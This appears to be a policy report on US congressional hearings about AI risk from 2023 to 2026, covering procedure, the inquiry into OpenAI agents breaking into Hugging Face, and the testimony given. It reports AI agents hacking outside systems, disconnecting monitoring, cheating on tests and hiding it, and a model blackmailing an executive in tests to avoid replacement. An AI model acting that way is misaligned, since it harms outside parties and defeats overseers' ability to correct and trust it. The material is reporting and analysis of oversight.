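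In the House, two members are enough to take testimony. The chair makes an opening statement, the ranking member usually makes another, and each witness then summarizes the written testimony in about five minutes. Members question the witnesses in turn, alternating between the parties, usually in order of seniority. The rules give each member five minutes with every witness, but according to *House Rules Which Govern the Committee Hearing Process*, an older guide from the House Rules Committee, the five minutes usually cover the whole panel. Members can send written questions afterward, and the committee eventually prints the transcript, the statements and the answers together. Senate hearings follow much the same order under that chamber's own rules.

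The majority also decides whether witnesses take an oath. Committees commonly require one in investigations and often skip it when they want views on policy. A sworn witness who knowingly lies about something material commits perjury, which carries up to five years in prison. A separate law against false statements carries the same maximum, requires no oath, and covers any investigation or review under a committee's authority. An oath therefore adds less legal risk for an executive than it might seem to. Neither law punishes an honest forecast that turns out wrong, and much testimony about AI consists of forecasts.

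### Who can issue a subpoena

Most witnesses accept an invitation to testify, and many are eager to do so. The House and Senate authorize their committees to subpoena those who decline, and each committee sets its own procedure. The Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas* (2026) found that most House committees let the chair issue subpoenas alone, though many require the chair to consult or notify the ranking member. The Energy and Commerce chair, for example, should consult the ranking member 72 hours ahead if practicable, but does not need the member's agreement.

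Senate chairs usually need the ranking member's agreement or a committee vote to issue a subpoena, but the Republican chair of the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee gained the power to issue them alone in 2025. Lawyers writing for Bloomberg Law (2025) called this a major expansion of investigatory power and reported that the Commerce Committee was considering the same change. Commerce's rules still let the ranking member object and force a vote.

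A minority can therefore delay some Senate subpoenas, but it cannot issue one in either chamber without help from the majority. Its members can propose a subpoena, but a majority must vote for it. Any three members of a House committee may also ask the chair to call a meeting, but if the chair does not schedule it, only a majority of the committee can.

Enforcing a subpoena is harder than issuing one. If someone refuses to comply, a House committee must ask the full House to act. The House can hold the person in contempt and refer the case to the Justice Department for prosecution, or it can authorize a civil lawsuit. Arnold & Porter's *The Midterm Elections Are Coming* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, notes that only a handful of people have been held in contempt in recent years and that the department has sometimes declined to prosecute. But recipients cannot easily challenge a subpoena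 either. According to Gibson Dunn's *The Power to Investigate*, courts will not usually review one before Congress tries to enforce it. A company that thinks a demand is improper may therefore have to refuse and risk contempt to get a court's review, though many negotiate instead.

In November 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, subpoenaed Sam Altman for information on OpenAI's dealings with foreign governments. Bloomberg Government's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI's CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025) reported that Jordan was worried foreign rules on harmful content would limit Americans' speech. Nine months later, when House Democrats wanted information about OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, they could only request it by letter.

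### The twenty-three questions

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, sent three letters on August 10, 2026. The letter to Altman (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) had 29 signatures and 23 numbered questions. The representatives asked OpenAI to answer by August 24 and to publish its logs of the incident. Some questions were about the breach, such as when the agents reached the internet and when OpenAI noticed. The representatives also asked how often in the past year an AI model working inside OpenAI had exceeded its authorized limits, and whether any model had left instructions for later models to find.

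A similar letter went to Anthropic, which had also disclosed that its agents had hacked other organizations during tests (Reuters, *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents*, 2026). In the third letter, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule open hearings at which the chief executives of the largest AI companies would testify under oath. The decision belonged to Johnson and the Republican committee chairs (Stanciuc, *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath*, 2026). Johnson had met Altman in June and called the meeting very productive.

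Anthropic replied on August 24 and OpenAI a week later. OpenAI told the representatives that it was building automated shutdown capabilities but did not provide the logs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). For much of the rest, it referred them to already public material, including its own account and METR's investigation.

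On September 2, Casar (2026) called OpenAI's response "insufficient" and listed nine matters it had left open. OpenAI had not said how many times its models had reached the internet without permission, described the reported cases in which monitoring had been disconnected, or identified any government agency it had told about the incident. In a letter to Anthropic the same day, Casar (2026) complained that the company had not fully answered most of the questions. Casar gave both companies a new deadline of September 15, which he had no more power to enforce than the first.

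Casar was not a neutral judge of the answers, and some of the questions invited evasion. One asked OpenAI to commit to guardrails that would "guarantee" it would not happen again, which no company could honestly promise. But OpenAI could have said how many unauthorized actions it knew about, or explained why it would not. At a hearing, a member could have immediately asked for that number again. A letter also carries less legal risk for the company, since the false-statements law probably does not cover replies to members acting without a committee's authority.

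The Speaker did not take up the request that month. On September 11, Solender (2026) reported in *Scoop* that congressional leaders had been largely silent on the dangers of AI. Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that the Democrats will take over committee chairs and subpoena power on January 3, 2027. A committee could then ask Casar's questions again, this time under subpoena, if its new chair chose to.

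### Who testifies and what they contribute

*How Are Politicians Informed?* (Ban, Park and You, 2023) is the largest study of congressional witnesses. It covers 74,082 hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018, and sorts the witnesses by the organization they came from.

| Affiliation | Share of witnesses, 1960–2018 |
|---|---|
| Federal agencies | 25.0% |
| Companies, trade associations and farm groups | 17.0% |
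| State and local government | 10.6% |
| Congress and its support agencies | 9.8% |
| Membership associations | 9.4% |
| Think tanks and universities | 8.5% |
| Nonprofits | 7.5% |
| Individual citizens | 2.8% |
| Labor unions | 2.3% |
| All others | 7.2% |

Congress hears from far fewer witnesses than it used to. House committees heard 29,665 in the Congress of 1977–79. By the end of the period studied, the number had fallen to about a fifth of its peak, although the data for the last two years were incomplete.

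Ban and colleagues counted words associated with analysis, as opposed to anecdote, in witnesses' testimony in House transcripts from 1997 onward. Officials and researchers used the highest proportion of such words, and citizens and religious representatives the lowest. In an average testimony of 1,923 words, officials used about 32 more of them than citizens did. The measure is crude, because a witness can use analytical words and still be wrong, but the result supports the idea that the choice of witnesses affects what kind of information members get.

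The choice of witnesses depends partly on what the chair wants from the hearing. When House committees were exploring a subject without a bill, they invited relatively more officials, researchers and corporate witnesses. When they had a bill, they invited relatively more witnesses from labor unions, trade associations and membership groups, whose support or opposition could decide its chances. Ban and colleagues interpret the first kind of hearing as an effort to learn and the second as an effort to test or build political support.

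Party control also affects who testifies. When the president's party did not control the House, the share of witnesses from federal agencies fell by 2.6 percentage points, and the share from think tanks and universities rose by two points. The drop was concentrated in subjects the president had emphasized in State of the Union speeches. House majorities apparently did not want to give the other party's administration a platform, even though its officials were among the most informative witnesses.

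Ban and colleagues also examined what happened after 1995, when Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment, whose studies some committees had relied on. Relative to other committees, the share of researchers among witnesses fell by at least 24 percent at the two House committees that had used the office most, the Science Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee, likely because the office's staff had helped them find the right experts. This suggests that a legislature with little expertise of its own may also be worse at finding it elsewhere. The evidence is not conclusive, since only two committees were in the affected group and House leaders cut committee staff at the same time.

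Companies have been far more prominent at some AI hearings than in the general record. The four witnesses at the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing on May 8, 2025, were all executives, from OpenAI, AMD, CoreWeave and Microsoft. According to Axios (2025), they pressed for minimal regulation and maximum government support. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, also favored light regulation.

### Where hearings break down

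A chair who already has a position can fill a panel with people who share it, and the minority's one or two witnesses may be too few to correct the impression the panel gives. *Hearings on the Hill*, a later book by Ban, Park and You, argues that close competition for control of government gives party leaders and interest groups more opportunities to shape what legislators hear.

The five-minute limit causes a different problem, because a member who questions four witnesses equally has only 75 seconds for each, including the question. That is enough time to ask whether a company supports a bill, but not to establish why an AI agent attacked another company's servers, especially if the witness is willing to talk until the time runs out. House rules allow a better method, in which a committee lets selected members question a witness for up to an hour, divided equally between the parties, and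 can give its staff a similar period. Committees can also conduct long transcribed interviews in private. Three House committees arranged one for December 1, 2026, with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia.

Several committees can investigate the same AI incident because no committee is dedicated to AI. On August 3 the Republican chair and the ranking Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, 2026). Casar's questions came a week later. Senator Richard Blumenthal sent a letter on September 9, and Hawley then opened the Senate investigation as head of a subcommittee that oversees disaster management, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*.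 The House Oversight Committee had already written to Altman in May about possible conflicts of interest at OpenAI. Its chairman, Comer (2026), cited a House rule that lets the committee investigate "any matter" at "any time".

Competition between committees can help, because a company cannot end an inquiry by winning over one chair. But different staffs also ask for the same facts and may get different versions. Casar wrote that METR's investigators could examine the period from June 26 to July 13, while the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited a report that OpenAI had given the investigators data on only one week.

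Witnesses can also stay away, as Altman did when Hawley's subcommittee invited him in September 2026. Executives who avoid a hearing may still talk to legislators in private. The Next Web reported in *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat* that the two were due to meet Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, in July, and that his spokesperson would not disclose the agenda.

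### The case for holding them anyway

The best argument for hearings is that they create a public record. In 2023 Altman told senators that Congress should create a federal agency to license and audit powerful AI models. Two years later, at the Commerce hearing, he said "none of this is rocket science" and urged Congress to keep doing what had worked. Fortune (2025) could compare the two appearances because both were public. No law penalizes a witness for changing his mind, but senators can ask what changed, and anyone can judge the answer. It is easier to hold a company to factual claims about its safety practices than to a policy position, because later documents or former employees may contradict those claims.

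Members can also learn from hearings, despite the speeches. Ban and colleagues cite earlier research showing that information from hearings affected the content of bills. They also find that committees call more experts before they have a bill, which is consistent with members using hearings to learn, though it shows only whom committees invited, not how much members learned. For AI, the best time for such a hearing is probably before the parties have settled on rival bills, while a chair can still invite a witness who might change members' minds.

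## What hearings on AI danger have heard and led to, 2023 to 2026

People who were building AI warned Congress early on that it might cause a catastrophe. Between May 2023 and September 2026, committees in both chambers questioned company executives, academics and outside testers about biological weapons, loss of control and AI agents that break into computers. By the end of that period, Congress had not passed a law requiring the developers of the most powerful models to get a license or submit to a safety test. Some of the witnesses' requests became bills, usually long after the witnesses had made them.

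### The Senate hearings of 2023

On May 16, 2023, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned Sam Altman of OpenAI, IBM's chief privacy officer Christina Montgomery, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had long criticized the industry's claims. The chairman, Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a clone of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. The senior Republican, Josh Hawley, would investigate OpenAI three years later.

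Blumenthal reminded Altman that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, then suggested that Altman may have been thinking of jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. Marcus later pointed out that Altman had never named his worst fear and said the senators should hear it. Altman then said he feared the industry would cause "significant harm to the world", but did not say how. Two weeks later he signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

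Altman proposed a federal agency that would license models above some level of capability and could revoke those licenses. He said a model that could help create new biological agents would be a good example of one that needed a license. He also wanted audits by independent experts and safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape. He said smaller companies and open-source projects should be spared, which partly answered the suspicion that OpenAI wanted rules to keep out competitors.

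Marcus asked for a safety review before wide release, like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) conducts for medicines, and an agency that could recall products. Montgomery disagreed with both men about the agency. IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI according to their risk and to rely on existing regulators.

The same subcommittee met again on July 25, with witnesses who spoke more directly about catastrophe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described six months of work with biosecurity experts on whether AI could supply the steps in making a biological weapon that are hard to find in textbooks or online. Models at the time could supply some of these steps, though unreliably, and Amodei thought they might supply all of them within two or three years. He asked for tighter control of the chip supply chain, mandatory testing and auditing of new models,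 and money for research on how to test them. In May 2025, Anthropic put stricter safeguards on its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would give meaningful help to someone making a biological weapon.

Yoshua Bengio told the senators that he had once expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries, but now thought it could come within a few years or decades. He wanted coordinated national and international rules and much more research, including on defenses against AI that escapes control. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, supported a new regulator and asked for a kill switch that operators would have to use if a system broke into other computers or replicated itself. OpenAI's agents broke into other computers in July 2026.

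Russell also urged the senators to go beyond the voluntary safety commitments that seven AI companies had made at the White House four days earlier. In September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley tried to do this by publishing an outline for a law under which an independent body would license the most advanced models. The industry remained divided over licensing. IBM's chief executive opposed it at a closed Senate forum that month, while other companies favored it, according to an attendee quoted by Fortune (2023).

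The outline never became law. In October 2023 President Biden met part of the request for testing with an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The subcommittee held another hearing in September 2024, with former insiders from AI companies. By May 2025 Altman, who had been the licensing agency's best-known supporter in the industry, was urging senators to keep regulation light.

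### Superintelligence and over-regulation in 2025

Competition with China shaped much of what members of Congress asked in 2025. On June 25 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party heard from Thomas Mahnken, a defense strategist; Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official working at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The chairman, Michigan Republican John Moolenaar, opened by comparing AI to the space race (transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025).

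Beall argued that there were two races. One was the familiar race for commercial and military advantage. The other was toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He described this second race as "humanity against time", because people might lose control of such a system whichever country built it. He asked Congress to set up a classified program to measure the risks of loss of control and weaponization. If uncontrollable systems seemed close, he wanted a narrow dialogue with China about them, while the two countries continued to compete on everything else.

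Clark agreed that winning the race without safety would not be enough. He thought AI comparable to "a country of geniuses in a data center" could be possible by late 2026 or early 2027. He described an experiment in which Anthropic gave Claude access to a fictional company's emails. The emails implied that an executive was having an affair and would soon replace Claude with another system, and in some runs Claude tried to blackmail him. Clark said models from every major laboratory behaved similarly in such tests, and that Anthropic had not seen this in real use. He wanted the government to fund testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small federal office, and to strengthen export controls on advanced chips.

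The ranking member, Illinois Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, had played a clip from *The Matrix* in his opening statement. He later got Clark to confirm that a model in another test had chosen to let a human die to save itself. Clark added that these were extreme scenarios designed to find problems, but Krishnamoorthi wanted him to simply say yes. Such exchanges make the danger vivid to the public but give a poor idea of how likely it is.

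Mahnken was wary of all this and said the United States could lose if "we take counsel of our fears and slow our momentum". He also thought too much of the discussion of AI was about bad things that could happen. Beall replied indirectly when a member asked about state regulation. He argued that light oversight of nuclear power had contributed to an accident, which then led to excessive regulation, and that modest federal rules on AI now could prevent a similar overreaction later. He also pointed out that a lead depends on both countries' speeds, so the United States could take some care and stay ahead if export controls slowed China down.

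Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi introduced a bill that day to keep Chinese and Russian AI models out of federal agencies. They had evidently written it before any witness spoke. Krishnamoorthi also said he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require artificial general intelligence, his term for AI that meets or exceeds human abilities, to be aligned with human values. The testimony is more likely to have influenced a Senate bill that Hawley and Blumenthal proposed in September 2025, which would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI for risks including loss of control and weaponization by foreign adversaries. Beall had requested something similar three months earlier, though no public evidence shows that the senators took the idea from him.

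Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made the fullest case against new rules before a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee in May 2025. In his written *Testimony, Hearing on "AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership"*, he argued that computers and the internet had flourished in America because Congress mostly left them alone in the 1990s. Legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in less than five months of 2025. He said a founder working in a dorm room could face hundreds of different definitions, compliance requirements and liability threats, which a large company could handle much more easily.

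Thierer asked for a moratorium on state and local AI rules that interfere with interstate commerce. As precedents, he cited a 1998 law that stopped states from imposing special taxes on the internet and a 2004 law that held back regulation of private human spaceflight. He argued that consumers would still be protected because laws on unfair business practices, civil rights and defective products already apply to AI. He also quoted Democratic governors, including Colorado's Jared Polis, who had signed a major AI law and then endorsed a federal moratorium.

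Thierer's argument about conflicting state rules is strong, and several people who want federal safety rules accept it. Beall told the select committee that, ideally, federal guardrails would replace state ones. But Thierer did not discuss loss of control, and the existing laws he listed mostly offer a remedy after someone has been hurt. That works for a biased hiring tool or a defective product, but helps much less with a disaster so large that no company could pay for the damage.

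Congress did not give Thierer what he wanted either. The House had included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it. Supporters renewed the effort in September, when three Republican witnesses, including Thierer, argued for overriding state AI laws at a House Judiciary subcommittee hearing, according to *AI Hearings* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump. As one option, Thierer suggested overriding only certain kinds of state law, such as rules for the most advanced models.

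### A roundtable and a private briefing

By 2026 members of both parties were voicing fears about AI that went beyond fraud or jobs. On April 16 a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable, which is less formal than a hearing, with AI executives, academics and companies that use the technology. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) reproduces a news account of it. Anthropic had recently announced that it was restricting access to a model called Mythos because of its hacking ability, and many members were worried. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel believed "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction".

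Robert Atkinson, founder of a technology think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us." But he urged the government to put serious funding into AI safety research, because people need to know much more about how the models work. Beall warned that the country could lose its lead in AI if Congress neglected the main security concerns. Spencer Overton, a law professor, told members that voters expected lawmakers, not companies, to protect them. Florida Democrat Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's ranking member, said he had no faith that Congress would act in time.

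A House Homeland Security subcommittee discussed more immediate security problems on June 4. Its witnesses included a Google executive and the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). Less than seven weeks later, OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach.

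Bernie Sanders complained at a public panel in April that there had been "no serious discussion" of the threat in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat*. His complaint was unfair given the 2023 hearings, although they had not led to a law. After the breach, he arranged the private briefing with Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra. Curi (2026) was first to report it, in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*. The Next Web noted that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was on the program.

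The briefing took place on September 16. *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* (Fourlis, 2026), an article for HuffPost's Greek edition, confirms that Hinton attended and reports that he warned afterward that Congress had perhaps a year to set limits. Three days later, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026) reported that the bipartisan briefing had encouraged Tegmark, who wants an "FDA for AI", similar to what Marcus wanted in 2023.

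Which senators attended is harder to establish. A machine-generated summary attached to the Greek article says Senator Rand Paul objected that Hinton's proposal for mandatory shutdown mechanisms could harm innovation, but this is weak evidence that Paul was there.

Sanders and Greg Casar had announced their own bill on September 3, almost two weeks before the briefing, so the briefing did not prompt it. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that the two were presenting the legislation on September 23 and that it included a new federal agency to oversee advanced AI. Violators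 could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty that Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026) compared to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

### The "Rogue AI" hearing of September 30, 2026

Two weeks after the private briefing, Hawley's Homeland Security subcommittee held the first public hearing devoted to the breach. The day before, President Trump and Speaker Mike Johnson had met AI executives at the White House. The executives signed a commitment to safety values that Trump called "morally binding", and Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). New Jersey Democrat Andy Kim, the subcommittee's ranking member, argued that the country could not rely on companies' voluntary commitments, much as Russell had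 in July 2023 when he asked senators to go further than a White House pledge.

Altman had declined Hawley's invitation. An OpenAI spokesperson said the invitation had arrived only on the Friday before the Wednesday hearing, and that the company had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks. Five days is short notice for a chief executive, but no one else from OpenAI was on the witness list either. The company's answers to Hawley's written questions were not due until the day after the hearing.

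Five people testified under oath, none of them from a company that builds AI models. Chris Painter of METR said that the break-in at Hugging Face "was actually just an offshoot" of the agents' larger effort to cheat on their tests and hide the cheating. A regulation that covered only hacking would therefore miss the earlier deception and apply only after an outsider had been hacked.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told the senators that researchers already see models "scheming", by which he meant knowingly deceiving people while pursuing other goals. He said the most advanced systems were improving faster than the tools for monitoring them. When Arizona Democrat Ruben Gallego asked how far off AI was from communicating in ways people could no longer clearly interpret, Hobbhahn answered, "Minus 12 months." The year before, researchers studying an OpenAI model had found reasoning that was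 partly not in English and that they could not fully understand. Hobbhahn added that other models could perhaps learn to translate it, but that this would be "a very brittle solution".

Hobbhahn recommended independent evaluations throughout a model's development, closer monitoring during training and use, and measures to keep models' reasoning readable. Apollo does such evaluations, so a legal requirement would probably bring it work. The proposal therefore deserves careful examination, but his admission that nobody can reliably read models' reasoning does not obviously serve Apollo's interests. Daniel Kokotajlo, the only witness whose testimony drew attention because he was a former employee of an AI company, spoke about the automation of AI research.

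Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a company that protects industrial control systems, gave the most practical testimony. He said AI was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry" for attacks on such systems, though not necessarily inventing new ones. His example, which Liu reported, was an AI-assisted attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The AI system showed the attacker a route to the network that ran the equipment and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default credentials. Many small and midsize American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks properly. Gaudette asked for updated laws on sharing information about threats and a clearer federal contact for utilities under attack. These modest requests would be worth granting even if the warnings about loss of control proved wrong.

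#### Who should pay

Hawley wanted to talk mainly about liability. "If you break it, you pay for it," he said. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), he compared AI agents to other products, whose makers are responsible when careless design causes serious damage. The bill he had announced the day before would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies, and to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes.

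Hawley's bill is weaker than the slogan because it requires proof of recklessness, which generally means showing that someone consciously ignored a serious risk. A company that had taken reasonable care could break something and owe nothing under the bill. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, wanted strict liability, under which the victim does not have to prove fault, when an AI agent causes physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. He also told senators that victims may already be able to sue under state law for negligence, which is easier to prove than recklessness, and that the Federal Trade Commission could act against unfair or deceptive practices.

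To that extent Ohm agreed with Thierer that existing law can deal with harm from AI, but they differed on whether it is enough. Ohm expected years of confusing court decisions without a new statute. A California court may issue one of the first decisions. On September 29 the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under the state's computer-access law, Liu reported. The group wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and does not ask for damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

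#### Whether slowing down helps China

The senators disagreed most over China, and not entirely along party lines. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, said repeatedly that the Chinese Communist Party wanted to destroy the American way of life. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said that if the United States paused, "we're not going to see China pause". Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, partly shared this worry and said that policymakers were caught "between a rock and a hard place".

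Gallego doubted the premise. He asked why China's government, which tightly restricts the internet and social media, would let rogue AI agents run loose in its economy. Agents that escape control would indeed threaten an authoritarian government as much as anyone, but a government can control its agents strictly and still race to build more capable ones, which was what worried Ernst. Much of what the witnesses had requested, such as independent tests, liability for damage and reporting of incidents, would not pause development. These measures would take American companies some time and money, though nobody at the hearing showed how much. The Sanders–Casar bill does include a pause, and Ernst's objection applies fully to it unless other countries agree to similar limits.

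### Laws passed, bills introduced and requests left waiting

As of the start of October 2026, Congress had not enacted any of the witnesses' main proposals on catastrophic risk, or Thierer's proposed moratorium.

| Request | Witness | Result in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| A federal agency to license powerful models | Altman, May 2023 | Outline by Blumenthal and Hawley in 2023; a new agency, though not necessarily a licensing one, in the Sanders–Casar bill of 2026 |
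| Independent audits of powerful models | Altman, May 2023; Amodei, July 2023 | Bipartisan House bill, July 2026 |
| A kill switch | Russell, July 2023 | AI Kill Switch Act, proposed July 2026 |
| Government tests for loss of control | Beall, June 2025 | Hawley–Blumenthal bill, September 2025 |
| A limited dialogue with China on superintelligence | Beall, June 2025 | No separate bill; the Sanders–Casar bill would direct the government to seek international agreements |
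| A moratorium on state AI rules | Thierer, May 2025 | Removed from a budget bill by the Senate, July 2025 |
| Strict liability for serious harm by AI agents | Ohm, September 2026 | Hawley announced a bill with a recklessness standard |

The dates suggest that testimony alone did little. Altman and Amodei had asked for audits, and Russell for a kill switch, about three years before OpenAI disclosed the breach. Within two days of the disclosure, members of Congress had proposed bills for both. Under the audit bill, Reuters reported, developers would submit their most powerful models to auditors accredited by the Commerce Department. The timing fits Tama's finding that commissions have more influence after a crisis. The hearings may have helped by making the ideas familiar, but the bills' sponsors could also have found them in many other places.

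The best chance of a law in 2026 was a bill that Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, was negotiating with Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. In early September, Semafor reported growing agreement behind the scenes, while progressives wanted something stricter. California Democrat Ro Khanna, for example, called for certification of new models, criminal penalties for companies and a new federal agency. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that OpenAI was the company most supportive of the Senate talks and that the bill could advance that week.

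Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported on September 29, the day before Hawley's hearing, that the two senators had no agreement and that the committee would not act before the election. Cruz said he was frustrated and that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the arrival of the new Congress. The Senate had therefore already put off its most promising AI safety bill, and the hearing came too late to affect the version senators had hoped to pass, though it could influence a later one.

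Cruz and Klobuchar had already succeeded with a narrower AI bill, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025. The act criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them quickly. The House passed it 409 to 2. The victims were real and identifiable, the remedy was simple, and nobody had to accept a forecast about future AI. A bill on loss of control has none of those advantages, although the Hugging Face breach gave its supporters an actual incident to cite.

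Congress also continued to hear about AI's benefits. On December 1, 2026, a House Science subcommittee held a hearing on how AI improves lives and speeds up discovery. The House Science Committee's *Innovation at Work* (2026) lists four witnesses: the technology chief of a biotechnology company, the head of an organization called A11yVets, the founder of a scientific research company, and the mathematician Terence Tao. Thierer warned that over-regulation would sacrifice benefits like these. Whether a safety law would delay them depends mostly on whom it covers. Altman proposed roughly, in 2023, a rule for the handful of companies training the most powerful models. Such a rule would hardly affect a small firm that uses AI to design medicines, unless it delayed the models the firm relies on. The moratorium on advanced development in the Sanders–Casar bill would be more likely to delay those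 models.

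## Scientists and engineers who left industry and testified

Committees have often turned to a company's former employees because executives can stay away from a hearing, as Sam Altman did in September 2026, or give answers that legislators cannot check. Former employees can describe things that outsiders never see, and they no longer answer to the company's managers, although secrecy agreements may still restrict them. But most of them left because they disagreed with the company, and they tend to mix what they witnessed with what they expect to happen.

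### Nuclear reactors, nicotine and Facebook

On February 2, 1976, the engineers Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor resigned from General Electric's nuclear division in California. Sixteen days later they testified to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Bridenbaugh had been managing a review of the Mark I, the containment structure around many of the company's reactors. If a large pipe broke, steam would rush into a pool of water at the bottom of the structure with a force the designers had not allowed for. Bridenbaugh thought the plants should shut down until someone had shown that they were safe, but his managers disagreed.

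General Electric and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission replied that they already knew about the problems and were working on them. Some people were also suspicious of the timing, because Californians were due to vote in June on a measure to restrict nuclear power and all three engineers campaigned for it. Voters rejected the measure by about two to one. The regulator let the plants run with a reduced safety margin while their owners reinforced the containments, which took until the 1980s. So Bridenbaugh was right about the flaw, but the regulator never agreed that it justified a shutdown.

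The three had also told the committee that the many defects in nuclear plants made an accident "a certain event", with only the time and place in doubt. Three years later a reactor at Three Mile Island, built by a different company, partly melted down. The accident fit their prediction, but the prediction had no deadline and could hardly have failed.

Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele, two psychologists, studied nicotine at a Philip Morris laboratory in Virginia in the early 1980s. The company was looking for a substitute that would be easier on the heart. DeNoble and Mele found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to get nicotine into their veins, a standard sign that a drug may be addictive. A scientific journal accepted their paper in 1983, but Philip Morris made them withdraw it and closed the laboratory the next year.

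DeNoble and Mele told this story to a House subcommittee on April 28, 1994. Two weeks earlier, the heads of seven tobacco companies had sworn to the same subcommittee that they believed nicotine was not addictive. Philip Morris argued that the rats had shown only a weak effect and no physical dependence. The company could not deny that the experiment had taken place, because the subcommittee's chairman, Henry Waxman, already had the unpublished paper. The Food and Drug Administration issued rules on tobacco in 1996, the Supreme Court struck them down in 2000, and Congress gave the agency authority over tobacco in 2009. DeNoble and Mele's information was ten years old when they testified, but it was still useful because it concerned what the company had known and when.

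Frances Haugen worked at Facebook as a product manager for just under two years and copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents before she left in 2021. On October 5 of that year she told a Senate Commerce subcommittee that the company knew its products harmed some children and put its profits first. According to one of the documents, 32 percent of teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse when they felt bad about their bodies.

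Facebook answered that the same research showed Instagram helping more struggling teenagers than it hurt on most of the problems surveyed, and that some findings came from as few as 40 people. It also pointed out that Haugen had managed nobody, had never attended a meeting at which top executives made a decision, and had not worked on teenagers' health. Her lack of experience was a fair reason to discount her opinions on the subject, but not the documents. The Senate passed a Kids Online Safety Act by 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not pass it before that Congress ended. Britain, where Haugen also testified, enacted an online safety law in 2023, though its government had published a draft before she spoke.

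### Geoffrey Hinton and the Senate hearing of 2024

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, after ten years there, so he could talk about the dangers of AI without worrying about the effect on the company. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on neural networks. He told the New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away, and no longer thought so. One of his reasons was that many copies of a digital model can each learn something different and then share it almost instantly, which human brains cannot do.

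None of this depended on company secrets, and Hinton said that Google had acted responsibly. He was offering a scientist's judgment, and Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with him and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, rejected it. Leaving Google made Hinton more independent, but it did not give legislators any new facts about the company.

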